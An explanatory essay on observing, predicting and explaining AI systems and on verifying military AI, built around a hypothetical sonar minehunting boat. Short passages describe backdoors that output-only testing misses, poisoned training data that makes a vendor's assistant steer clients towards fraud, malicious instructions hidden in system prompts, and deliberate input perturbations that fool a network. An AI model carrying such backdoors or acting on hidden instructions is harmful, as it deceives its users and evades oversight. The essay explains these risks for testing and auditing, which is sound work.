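# Observability, predictability and explicability of AI systems, and their use in validating military AI

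## What it means to observe, predict and explain an AI system

Observability, predictability and explicability are properties that people look for in an AI system and often confuse with one another. Observability is the degree to which someone can read the system's internal state directly or infer it from its outputs. Predictability is the degree to which a given person or method can forecast the system's behaviour under stated conditions and over a stated period. Explicability, which many writers call explainability, is the degree to which someone can give a stated audience a true and usable account of why the system behaved as it did.

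Simple software is usually observable, predictable and explicable all at once. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a typical case, an air-defence system that fires when an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a specific trajectory. A programmer wrote that condition, so anyone with the source code can find it, work out which objects will meet it and cite it afterwards as the reason the weapon fired. The ICRC warns that even rule-based systems can still surprise their users in what they hit. Most current AI runs on neural networks, which contain no such written condition to look up.

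### Training a neural network

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, which for a picture means the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, called weights, adds up the products together with a constant b, and commonly replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

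The result, a, is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, for instance a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy unit receives three neighbouring pixels and has weights 2, 1 and −3, with b = −1. Two bright pixels followed by a dark one (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) give 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 1 = 1.3. If the third pixel is also bright (0.9), the total is −1.1 and the activation is 0. The unit therefore responds to a bright patch with a shadow beside it, which is roughly how a solid object on the seabed appears in sonar. The network's weights are the same for both pictures, but the activation changes because it also depends on the input.

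Nobody chooses the weights one by one. Engineers start from random values, or from values that an earlier network learned on other pictures. They feed in an example whose right answer they know and measure the error with a formula called the loss. For a picture that does contain a mine, a common loss is −ln p, where p is the score the network gave to "mine". A score of 0.2 costs 1.61 and a score of 0.9 costs only 0.11. Calculus gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the loss, and the computer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

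w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, the engineers usually freeze the weights and install the network. Some systems keep learning in use, which, as the ICRC notes, makes them even less predictable.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the training data, but typically not the final values of the weights, so they only partly determine how the network solves the problem. They accept this because learning often finds solutions that no programmer would have thought of. For example, Kwon, Choi and colleagues report in *Mine-JEPA* (2026) that early programs for classifying mines in sonar images relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as the geometry of echo and shadow or the similarity to a template, and these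 often worked poorly when data were scarce. A trained person can recognise a mine in a sonar image without being able to write a rule that covers every mine, angle and seabed.

### The minehunting boat

Suppose a navy has an uncrewed boat that tows a side-scan sonar, which sends sound out sideways and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. A neural network on board divides the picture into small squares, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and flags any square above 0.5 as a possible mine. The crew of a ship some miles away watch the flags and decide what to investigate. The boat passes over a mine lying on rippled sand, but the network gives that square a score of 0.12 and does not flag it. A diver finds the mine a week later.

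The smaller of the two networks that Kwon and colleagues built has 5.5 million weights. The team started with weights that an earlier network had learned from ordinary photographs, then trained them further on about 153,000 unlabelled squares cut from 1,170 sonar images, and finally on 706 labelled squares. Over ten runs, the network recognised an average of about 91% of the test squares that held mine-like objects. This figure is rough because the test set had only 86 squares.

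Engineers can read all of the boat's internal numbers. The network's 5.5 million weights, at four bytes each, fill a file of about 22 megabytes. An engineer who has the sonar picture of the missed mine can run it through the network again and print every activation. If the boat did not store the picture, the engineer cannot recover that morning's activations, even if the navy shares the weights.

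From the network's 91% success rate, the crew can expect it to miss about two mines in twenty, but they can't predict which two. A better forecast is possible without examining the network's internals. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from SeeByte, a company that makes software for underwater vehicles. The program inserts simulated objects at random places in the sonar image that the vehicle has just taken, runs the detector, and records which objects it finds. Averaging the results over many rounds produces a map of where the detector tends to fail. The detector performed poorly on marine growth and much better on flat seabed, and detection also became harder at long range, where shadows lengthen. The process takes between half a second and a minute per image, which is fast enough for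 a vehicle to go back over the difficult areas before it returns.

Such a map is only as good as the simulated objects in it. Guerneve and colleagues also found that the difficulty of a piece of seabed depends on the viewing direction, so a full picture takes two passes at right angles. Still, a crew that had one might well have known not to rely on an empty screen over the ripples, because the map would have given them a useful prediction, though no explanation.

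To explain why a sonar network missed a mine is to identify what led to the error. For example, the network may have responded to ripples in the seabed instead of the mine, and there is some evidence for a fault of that kind. In *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification*, Basha and Nambiar (2025) trained a network on most of about 2,500 real and simulated sonar images of ships, planes, mines, people and bare seabed. It scored 99% on the test images and classified all 80 mines correctly. They then applied LIME, which alters parts of an image, records how the output changes, and marks the regions that seem to matter most. Many of the marked regions were seabed. After they retrained the network to separate objects from background, accuracy stayed at 99%, but the marks moved onto the objects.

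Two networks with the same score had apparently reached it in different ways. The LIME evidence for this is uncertain, because Basha and Nambiar themselves say that LIME often picks out irrelevant regions. They also tuned the LIME explainer as well as the network, so some of the improvement in the pictures may come from the tool. However, their plots of the network's internal features also suggest a difference, since seabed images overlapped with ships, mines and planes before the retraining and were separate from them afterwards.

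None of this explains why the system failed to flag the mine. An investigator could paste the same mine onto flat sand and see whether the score rises above 0.5. If it did, that would be decent evidence that the ripples caused the low score in this instance, but it would not show how the 5.5 million weights produced that score. Whether this is enough of an explanation depends on who wants it and what they want it for.

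### Who is asking

Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik holds that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter also depends on the person. Machine-learning developers can typically see every weight in their system, yet Zednik observes that they are often the first to ask for further explanation.

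Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, turned the same idea into a list of roles: those who create a system, operate it, make decisions based on its output, are subject to those decisions, have their personal data in it, or examine it. In one of their scenarios, a military operation to kill or capture a target, analysts are the operators, a mission commander makes the decision and a tribunal examines it afterwards. The target also has a role, as someone who wants to know how to avoid detection. The list is slightly different for the boat, because sonar images of the seabed contain no personal data and testing before use is a different job from investigating afterwards.

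| Person | What they can observe | What they want to foretell | What they want explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every weight, and the activations for any stored picture | Whether new training data will cure the misses | Which part of the data or the network led to the low score |
| Tester | Whatever the contract allows, perhaps only inputs and outputs | How often the boat will miss mines in the conditions the navy has named | Whether correct flags depend on the mine or on its surroundings |
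| Operator | Flags and scores on a screen | Where in today's search area an empty screen means little | Why this flag appeared, in a form short enough to act on |
| Commander | The operator's report | The risk to ships that will use the channel | The grounds for sending them through |
| Investigator | Logs and sonar pictures, if anyone kept them | Whether sister boats will miss the same kind of mine | The cause of this particular miss, with evidence |
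| Enemy | The boat's movements, or a captured boat | Which mines and which seabeds will defeat the network | Why it misses, so as to lay more mines that way |

The last row complicates any general call to make military AI more predictable, because the navy is worse off if the enemy can predict a miss.

An explanation that helps one person may not help another. Basha and Nambiar used heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affected a network's output, to find a fault they could try to remove through training. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) reports tests of heat maps in an operational setting, underwater mine hunting. Operators classified sonar images with no help, with a network's answer, or with a network's answer and a heat map. The heat maps did not improve the classifications and lengthened the response time, though half of the operators saw some use in them.

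### Verification and validation

Someone has to check the boat before any of these people relies on it. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) gives the familiar short versions, "building the system right" and "building the right system".

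Suppose the boat's specification requires the network to flag at least 90 of the 100 mines in a reference set of sonar images, and to process each square within a tenth of a second. A tester verifies the network by running the set, counting 91 flags and checking the timings. To validate it, the navy has to consider the strait it means to clear. The seabed there may be rock and weed, while the reference images showed sand. The enemy may lay a type of mine that the set left out, or false alarms may arrive so fast that the crew stop looking at them. Any of these could lead to the loss of a ship even though the network meets the specification. Conversely, a network that takes twice the permitted time fails verification, but the crew might never notice the delay.

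Both checks are harder for a neural network than for the air-defence rule. A verifier can compare a hand-written rule directly with the specification, but has to check a network mostly by running examples and counting the results. The ICRC notes that testers cannot try every input or even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. A 96-by-96-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256⁹²¹⁶ possible versions, a number with more than 22,000 digits. Validation is harder still because the network is one part of a larger process that includes tired people and other equipment.

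In the 1980s, as Preece and colleagues recall, builders of rule-based "expert systems" distinguished two kinds of explanation. A trace of the program's working answered the question "How?" and helped developers with debugging, and so with verification. A rationale answered the question "Why?" and helped users decide whether to trust the output, which belonged more to validation. For the boat, a printout of activations is a trace. It would be of little use to the crew, who want a rationale. Modern techniques can supply rationales that justify an output without showing the working that produced it.

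### Why armed forces need the words kept apart

An armed force has to approve a system before use, operate it under pressure, answer for the results and keep its weaknesses from the enemy. These tasks depend on different properties of the system, and each property has to be improved in a different way. A contract that gives the navy the weight file makes the network more observable, and sea trials over rippled sand make it more predictable. Even with both, a board of inquiry into a sunken ship may find that nobody can explain why the network gave that square a score of 0.12.

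Writers disagree about how much that last gap matters. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether good test results are enough when the method behind them remains unknown. He writes that the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce a disaster. He grants that people make mistakes too, but thinks their mistakes are easier to identify and learn from. Nicholas Carroll, in a February 2026 article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, adds that officers must justify wartime decisions to their superiors, to political leaders and to the public. On the other side, Preece and colleagues point to medicine, where doctors use some drugs that solid evidence shows to work, even though the mechanism is unclear. They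 also concede that a proven treatment can fail in a new setting for reasons nobody knew about, roughly as happened with the boat over the ripples.

Official and academic language often blurs these distinctions. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), states two separate demands, that AI should do what people expect and that it should do so for intelligible reasons. When UNIDIR published the study, it complained in *Mystery Machines* of "significant ambiguity" about what "predictable" and "understandable" mean. "Transparency" is even more ambiguous. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, finds that debates on military AI use it to mean explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and also the disclosure of information between governments, which is a diplomatic matter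 and might not help the boat's own crew understand the system. Pégny and Ibnouhsein, writing in French about algorithms in general, separate uses of the word that describe a program, such as its intelligibility, from uses that set a standard for how it is used, such as fairness. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, attribute the lack of agreement on "explainable" to the fact that several distinct communities have a stake in what it means.

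"Black box" has a similar problem. Carroll's definition in The Forge, a system whose workings are "not visible or comprehensible to its users", covers both a failure of observability and a failure of explicability. The ICRC applies the term to networks that give an output without anyone knowing how or why. Strictly, a black box is a system that people judge only by its inputs and outputs, either because the inside is hidden from them or because they do not understand it. The inside is hidden from an enemy watching the boat from the shore, though capturing a copy of the weights would change that. The developer already has the weights but does not understand how the system works.

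## Observability: what can be seen of a system's inner state

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined observability precisely for control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. By his definition, a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state by watching its outputs over time. The state is the set of numbers that, together with any later inputs, determines what the system will do next. For a boat moving in a straight line, the state could be just a position and a velocity.

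### Kalman's test

The definition comes with a test for linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. If the state x contains n numbers and nothing disturbs the system, then

x′ = Ax and y = Cx

Here x′ is the rate at which the state changes and y is what the sensors measure. The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes which parts of it the sensors pick up. A single reading is rarely enough to solve for x, but the rate at which the reading changes gives another equation, y′ = CAx, and the rate at which that rate changes gives a third, y″ = CA²x. Stacking C, CA, CA² up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. If its rank, the number of independent rows, equals n, only one state fits the readings and the system is observable.

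Suppose the minehunting boat holds a straight course at constant speed. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, with p′ = v and v′ = 0, so A = [0 1; 0 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. If a satellite receiver measures position, then C = [1 0] and CA = [0 1]. These two rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the readings determine both position and velocity. If the readings are 100 metres and, ten seconds later, 130 metres, the velocity is 3 metres per second.

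If the boat has only a speedometer, then C = [0 1] and CA = [0 0], so the observability matrix has rank 1. The speedometer shows 3 metres per second wherever the boat started, so we cannot work out the boat's position from its readings, however long we record them.

The boat is the same in both cases and only the sensor differs. The test also assumes that the observer knows A and C, that is, how the machine works. Its result is only yes or no, and it doesn't account for the noise in real sensors. Two position fixes a tenth of a second apart, each wrong by a few metres, can give a velocity that is wrong by tens of metres per second.

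Neural networks are not linear, so the rank test does not apply to them directly, but Kalman's question still makes sense. The boat's network turns the 9,216 pixels of a square into one score. A vast number of different activation patterns produce a score of 0.12, so a crew that sees only the score cannot tell which one occurred. Watching for longer does not help here, although it did with the position fixes, because the network keeps nothing from one square to the next.

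A language model does carry information from one step to the next, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adds it to the text so far, and rereads that text before writing the next. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) took the model's state to be the window of text it reads, and proved that a user can reconstruct this state from the output if the model has no hidden text. Once the model has written enough to fill the window, the user has seen everything in it. A user who knows the opening prompt knows the state from the start. Since modern windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, in practice the user needs to know the prompt.

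The proof fails if the provider adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not see. Several different internal histories can then produce the same answer. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could hide malicious instructions in this prompt without changing the weights. Without a hidden prompt, the text determines the activations, but the user still needs the weights to calculate them.

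### Reconstructing, reading and recording

Engineers now use "observability" to mean two things other than reconstructing a system's inner state from its outputs. One is reading that state directly, without inference, by opening the file of weights or printing the activations. The other is keeping records while the system is in service. Envisioning's glossary entry *Observability* lists the usual ones: logs of inputs and outputs, metrics such as response time or data drift, and traces that follow a single request through all the software that handles it. Telemetry is the part of these records that a system transmits while it operates.

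A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The weights of the boat's model don't help explain the missed mine if nobody kept the picture. A navy might also have perfect records of a rented model whose weights it has never seen.

### What each level of access allows

In practice, an examiner is limited by what they can get access to. The table applies the usual levels of access to the minehunting boat. Each row assumes the examiner also has everything in the rows above it.

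| The examiner has | This makes it possible to | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (flag or no flag) | Count misses and false alarms on pictures of the examiner's choosing | Whether a miss was narrow, and any fault that those pictures do not provoke |
| Output probabilities (the scores) | Tell a near miss (0.49) from a distant one (0.12), and notice scores sinking before flags disappear | How the network arrived at a score |
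| Weights | Rerun a stored picture, read every activation, calculate which changes to the picture would raise the score, and compare the file with an earlier version | What the network learned from |
| Training data and history | Check whether the training pictures included rippled sand, or trace a fault to wrongly labelled examples | What the boat met at sea, unless it kept records |

Output probabilities make rare dangerous answers easier to find. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous one-word answer to some question once in a thousand tries. A tester who sees only the answers has to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of catching it, whereas one who sees the probability of every possible next word can find it on the first try. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give more accurate estimates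 as a main reason for granting access to these probabilities. They also warn that an outsider can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

Charnock and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about testing by outputs alone. This method leaves most inputs untried and has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. Testers who can alter a model's weights or activations have sometimes uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning missed. Testers also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but two groups that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had less than a week.

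Auditors often name these levels by colour, but the terms are not standard. "Black-box" access usually means outputs only, and "white-box" access includes the weights. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internals, such as probabilities and some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for an investigator who has logs and prompts but none of the internals. A navy contracting for grey-box access should therefore check which meaning applies. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) and other sources use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code and documents. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely if ever receive the training data or the internals.

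### Buying a closed commercial model

An armed force that buys a closed model, whose maker keeps the weights private, is in some ways an outsider too. In August 2025 the Pentagon advised its contracting officers to plan how to secure rights to model weights, training data and documentation wherever a programme might retrain a model or move it between platforms. The guidance notes that companies may sell AI as a service rather than as a product. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* points out that under a service contract the government may be unable to do anything to the model directly, and that developers tend to keep their models as black boxes to protect their most valuable property.

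The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies promised briefings on how their models perform, and the Pentagon could give them test data drawn from military uses. This helps both sides judge a model from its outputs, but briefings cannot replace access to the model's weights.

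How much a vendor can see of its deployed models varies from one deal to another. Anthropic told a US appeals court that it can neither observe its models nor shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them, though the Pentagon can test them beforehand, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. The company has also said that its staff cannot read what military users type. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. The public cannot check how much OpenAI sees, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract papers it released to The Intercept.

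According to Anthropic, the vendor has the model's weights and training history, while the Pentagon has the prompts and answers. Neither can reconstruct what happened inside the model on a given day without the other's help. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that no single party sees all of a complex AI system, since internal teams have the deepest technical access while outsiders often encounter behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

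This limited view contributed to the companies' dispute with the government, or at least made it harder to settle. In September 2026 the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A federal judge in California had found a parallel action against the company unlawful. Anthropic says that it can update the military's models only with the government's approval, but the government could approve an update without being able to inspect it. A buyer with the weights of both versions could at least confirm that something had changed and start looking for the effect, whereas a buyer who sees only the answers would have to put the same questions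 to both versions and hope that some of them triggered the changed behaviour.

### A torpedo with a broken wire

Observability can also disappear during a mission. Many torpedoes trail a thin wire or optical fibre that sends their depth, speed, heading and sonar detections back to the crew of the submarine that fired them. Suppose the wire snaps and the torpedo carries on alone, running a conventional program that its engineers know line by line. The engineers still understand the program just as well, but the crew no longer receive any output from which they could work out the torpedo's state. In Kalman's equations, the output matrix C is now zero, so the observability matrix has rank zero.

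The crew can still calculate where the torpedo should be, starting from its last message, but they have no new data to correct the calculation. At 25 metres per second, an unnoticed heading error of one degree puts the torpedo about 260 metres off its expected track after ten minutes. It may also have met a decoy and turned, as its program requires, without the crew knowing. The submarine's own sonar might detect the torpedo and provide some of the missing information.

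The torpedo is still explicable, in that its engineers could explain any turn it made if they knew what its sonar had detected. To explain this particular run, they need a recording that survived it. If the torpedo carried no recorder, or the recorder was destroyed in the explosion, several explanations may fit equally well.

The makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek have published some or all of the details of their models, including weights that anyone, even an enemy, can download. An armed force that runs such a model on its own computers can log every prompt and read every activation, so it can observe far more than it could with a rented model. But if the maker has withheld the training data, the force may be unable to find out whether somebody planted a backdoor in that data, or whether the model was trained on questions from the force's acceptance test.

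Such a model is highly observable by the definition used here, because its internal state can be read. But it lacks traceability, the records that would let someone reconstruct how its makers built it. Buyers who ask for "transparency" may get the weights and discover later that they needed those records.

### What recording costs and what it misses

Records of an AI system's inner state must be made before they are needed, because some of the evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it is lost. Activations disappear first, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. The full text a language model was processing is also usually lost when the request ends, unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of a fault's origin, but they generally stay with the developer, where the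 people first affected by the fault cannot examine them.

Recording everything is rarely practical. Suppose the boat's network examines ten squares a second and computes half a million activations for each, at four bytes apiece. Storing them all would take 72 gigabytes an hour. The pictures, at one byte per pixel, take about a third of a gigabyte an hour and are enough to recompute the activations later, so it makes sense to keep the pictures, the settings and the network's version. Sending the pictures to the ship during the search is harder because it requires a steady 0.7 megabits per second. The scores need only about 320 bits per second, so a boat with a weak radio link might send those and bring the pictures home, though the pictures would be lost if the boat sank.

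Good logs may also not be enough to explain why a system misbehaved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant, bought from an outside provider, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show from its logs that a suspicious document in the assistant's library does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the recorded safety checks ran as configured. This rules out some explanations but does not identify the cause. The provider, which holds the weights and the training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator, which has only the outputs, can show that the assistant behaves badly but not why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that even the provider's methods are approximate and give indications more than proof.

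In their scenario, the provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator starts work, so the regulator is testing a different system from the one that caused the harm. As a remedy, they propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and stored documents that produced it, but nobody has yet established a standard way to provide one. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so an armed force has to write such requirements into its own contracts.

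Systems made of many parts have another kind of gap, because the parts' records may be hard to combine. If the boat's sonar, its network, the radio link and the display on the ship come from four suppliers, each may keep a log in its own format and by its own clock. An investigator could have a complete record from every supplier and still not be able to tell whether a flag reached the screen before the crew turned away.

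## Predictability: how well a system's behaviour can be foretold

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) treats predictability as how well someone can foretell what a system will do. This includes its mistakes as well as its successes, so a torpedo that sank at every launch would be perfectly predictable, though useless. The crew who send a boat into a strait need to know beforehand what it will do, whereas an investigator uses records to work out what it did.

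A claim that a system is predictable means little unless it specifies who is predicting what, in which conditions, how far ahead and how accurately. For the minehunting boat, a complete claim might be that an engineer with the kind of failure map that Guerneve and colleagues describe can identify, within a minute of the scan, the patches of seabed where the network will miss most mines, and is right about nine patches in ten. The crew could not do this without the map, nor could the engineer do it a month ahead for a sea that nobody has scanned. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) similarly write of weapons in general, in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that predictability is not a static or universally measurable quality, because it depends on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system.

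### What there is to predict

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel distinguishes three senses of "predictability". In the technical sense, a system is predictable if it performs in use as it did in tests. In the operational sense, it is predictable if someone can anticipate its individual actions. People also call a system predictable when they can anticipate the effects of using it.

A mine-hunting boat that found 91% of the mines in testing is predictable in the technical sense if it also finds 91% of those in the strait. Its crew may still be unable to predict which squares it will flag or, if it plans its own route, where it will be in an hour. Some of that uncertainty is deliberate, because navies let a boat choose its route when nobody knows beforehand what it will meet. Even a crew that could predict every square it flags might not be able to predict whether ships will get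 through the strait, which also depends on the divers, the weather and the enemy.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes a research field of that name, focuses mostly on predicting whether a system's output will be good, rather than what the output will be. People often use AI to get something they could not have produced themselves, such as an original speech. If they could predict every word, they would not need the system, but they do want to know in advance whether the speech will persuade its audience or contain anything offensive. The paper calls such measurable outcomes "validity indicators". Correctness and safety are the obvious ones, but energy use or response time would also qualify.

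The forecast can come from a person (the boat crew's hunch), from the system's own estimate of its confidence (the network's score), or from a separate program trained on past results (the failure map). A system's own confidence can be badly misleading. The network gave the mine it missed a score of 0.12, which looks like a fairly firm "no". Forecasts can be made before the system runs, or after it has produced an output but before anyone uses it, as when a filter checks a chatbot's answer. Waiting for the output makes the forecast easier, but it doesn't help when the output is an action that can't be undone, such as firing a weapon.

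The paper defines unpredictability, Q, as the average error of the best available forecaster:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here v is what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure), p̂ is the probability of success the forecaster gave, S is a penalty for the gap between them, and E is the average over the cases of interest. The minimum is over a stated set of forecasters with limited data and computing power. Q can therefore fall without any change to the system if somebody finds a better way to forecast it.

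The penalty has to be a "proper scoring rule", which gives forecasters the lowest average penalty when they state the probability they believe. A common choice is the Brier score, (p̂ − v)², where p̂ is the forecast probability of success and v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

### Why accuracy is not predictability

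Suppose two detectors count the small boats in photographs of a harbour mouth, and each gets 10% of the counts wrong. Detector A's errors follow no pattern. One photograph in ten is foggy, and Detector B gets all of those wrong and no others.

For detector A, nobody can do better than to forecast a 0.9 chance of success for every picture. This costs 0.1² = 0.01 when the count is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong, so the expected Brier score is

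0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

For detector B, the forecaster checks for fog, predicts 1 in clear air and 0 in fog, and is always right, so the expected score is 0. The forecaster does not need to know why the detector fails in fog.

The result changes if the forecast has to be made the night before. A forecaster who knows only that fog affects one picture in ten scores 0.09 for detector B as well. If a weather report gives a fifth of the pictures a one-half chance of fog and rules out fog for the rest, the forecaster scores 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Detector A may also be less random than it seems. If someone noticed that it failed only when the sun was low over the water, its score would drop to 0 too.

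The harbour guards' choice of detector should depend on what else they can use in fog. If they can send out a patrol, B is better, because they can rely on it completely in clear weather and ignore it in fog. If they have nothing else, they need A, which is still right nine times in ten. B also has the drawback that an enemy who knew its weakness would wait for fog.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. It gives the example of six self-driving cars with the same average success rate, 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another does worse as the fog thickens, and two respond to a mixture of both. The last two show no pattern that a simple formula could capture. Passengers who know the route and the weather can decide whether to trust one of the first four cars, but with the last two they are more or less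 guessing. The paper calls the conditions in which someone can reliably predict good results the system's "validity envelope". A navy could use the same idea to set its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it approves a system for use. The argument is weaker for a navy that can't choose its conditions, and the paper accepts that developers have to balance predictability against performance, since a system that always fails is predictable but useless.

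### Why determinism is not predictability

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input if it starts in the same state. It seems natural to expect such a system to be predictable, and a computer program to be deterministic unless someone has deliberately added randomness.

In a language model, a setting called temperature controls the randomness. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

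*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

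The cause is how computers round numbers. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it can't store enough digits to keep the 0.1 in so large a number. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. The order of addition therefore slightly affects the result. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change made the system slower, and a trial job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

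*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that changing the number or version of the chips can alter a model's answers. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different result. A navy that repeats a supplier's tests on its own computers may therefore get a different score for the same model.

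A system can vary and still be predictable in the respects that matter. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so a forecast that the model would get his birthplace right would have been correct all 1,000 times.

The reverse can also happen. Consider a program that repeats one line of arithmetic:

x → 4x(1 − x)

One program repeatedly turns a number between 0 and 1 into another. Nothing about it is hidden or random, and each value is explained by the one before it. Yet if the starting number comes from a measurement with a small error, the forecast soon fails. Starting from 0.3, the program reaches 0.0434 after ten steps and 0.942 after twenty. Starting from 0.300001, it reaches 0.0430 after ten steps but 0.033 after twenty.

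Writing x as sin²θ shows why. The next value is then 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an error of one millionth becomes as large as the whole range of x. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

The program's long-run behaviour is nevertheless easy to predict. From almost any starting point, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 and a third above 0.75. A forecaster can do little more than give these odds for the thousandth value, but can predict with some confidence that about 333 of the next thousand values will fall below 0.25. An AI system's error rate can be easier to predict than its individual errors for a similar reason.

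### Sources of unpredictability

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates the problem with a curve fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together. It strays from the parabola in a wide gap between two points, where a more flexible formula, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly. The model still gives an answer in the gap, with no sign that the answer is unreliable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions for similar reasons.

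Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that, because war makes it hard to collect realistic data, autonomous systems will not always perform as they did in tests and will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

The effects of some kinds of shift can be predicted, so "impossible" is too strong for them. Suppose the boat's network finds 95% of mines on flat sand and 60% on ripples. If 90% of the test pictures show flat sand and the rest show ripples, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. In a strait where 70% of the seabed is rippled, the figure falls to 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%. A navy that has measured both rates and surveyed the strait can forecast this drop before the boat leaves harbour. But if the enemy lays a mine of a shape that appears in nobody's data, the navy has no detection rate to use in the calculation, and Holland Michel's description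 fits.

**Small changes in the input** can make a network fail on a picture that looks just like one it got right. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of the 9,216 pixels in a square sonar image by either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, too little for a person to see, mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.05. If someone who knows the weights chooses the direction for each pixel, changes of the same size all add up and shift the total by 4.6. A tester who tries only random noise would conclude that the network is stable and miss its vulnerability to deliberate changes.

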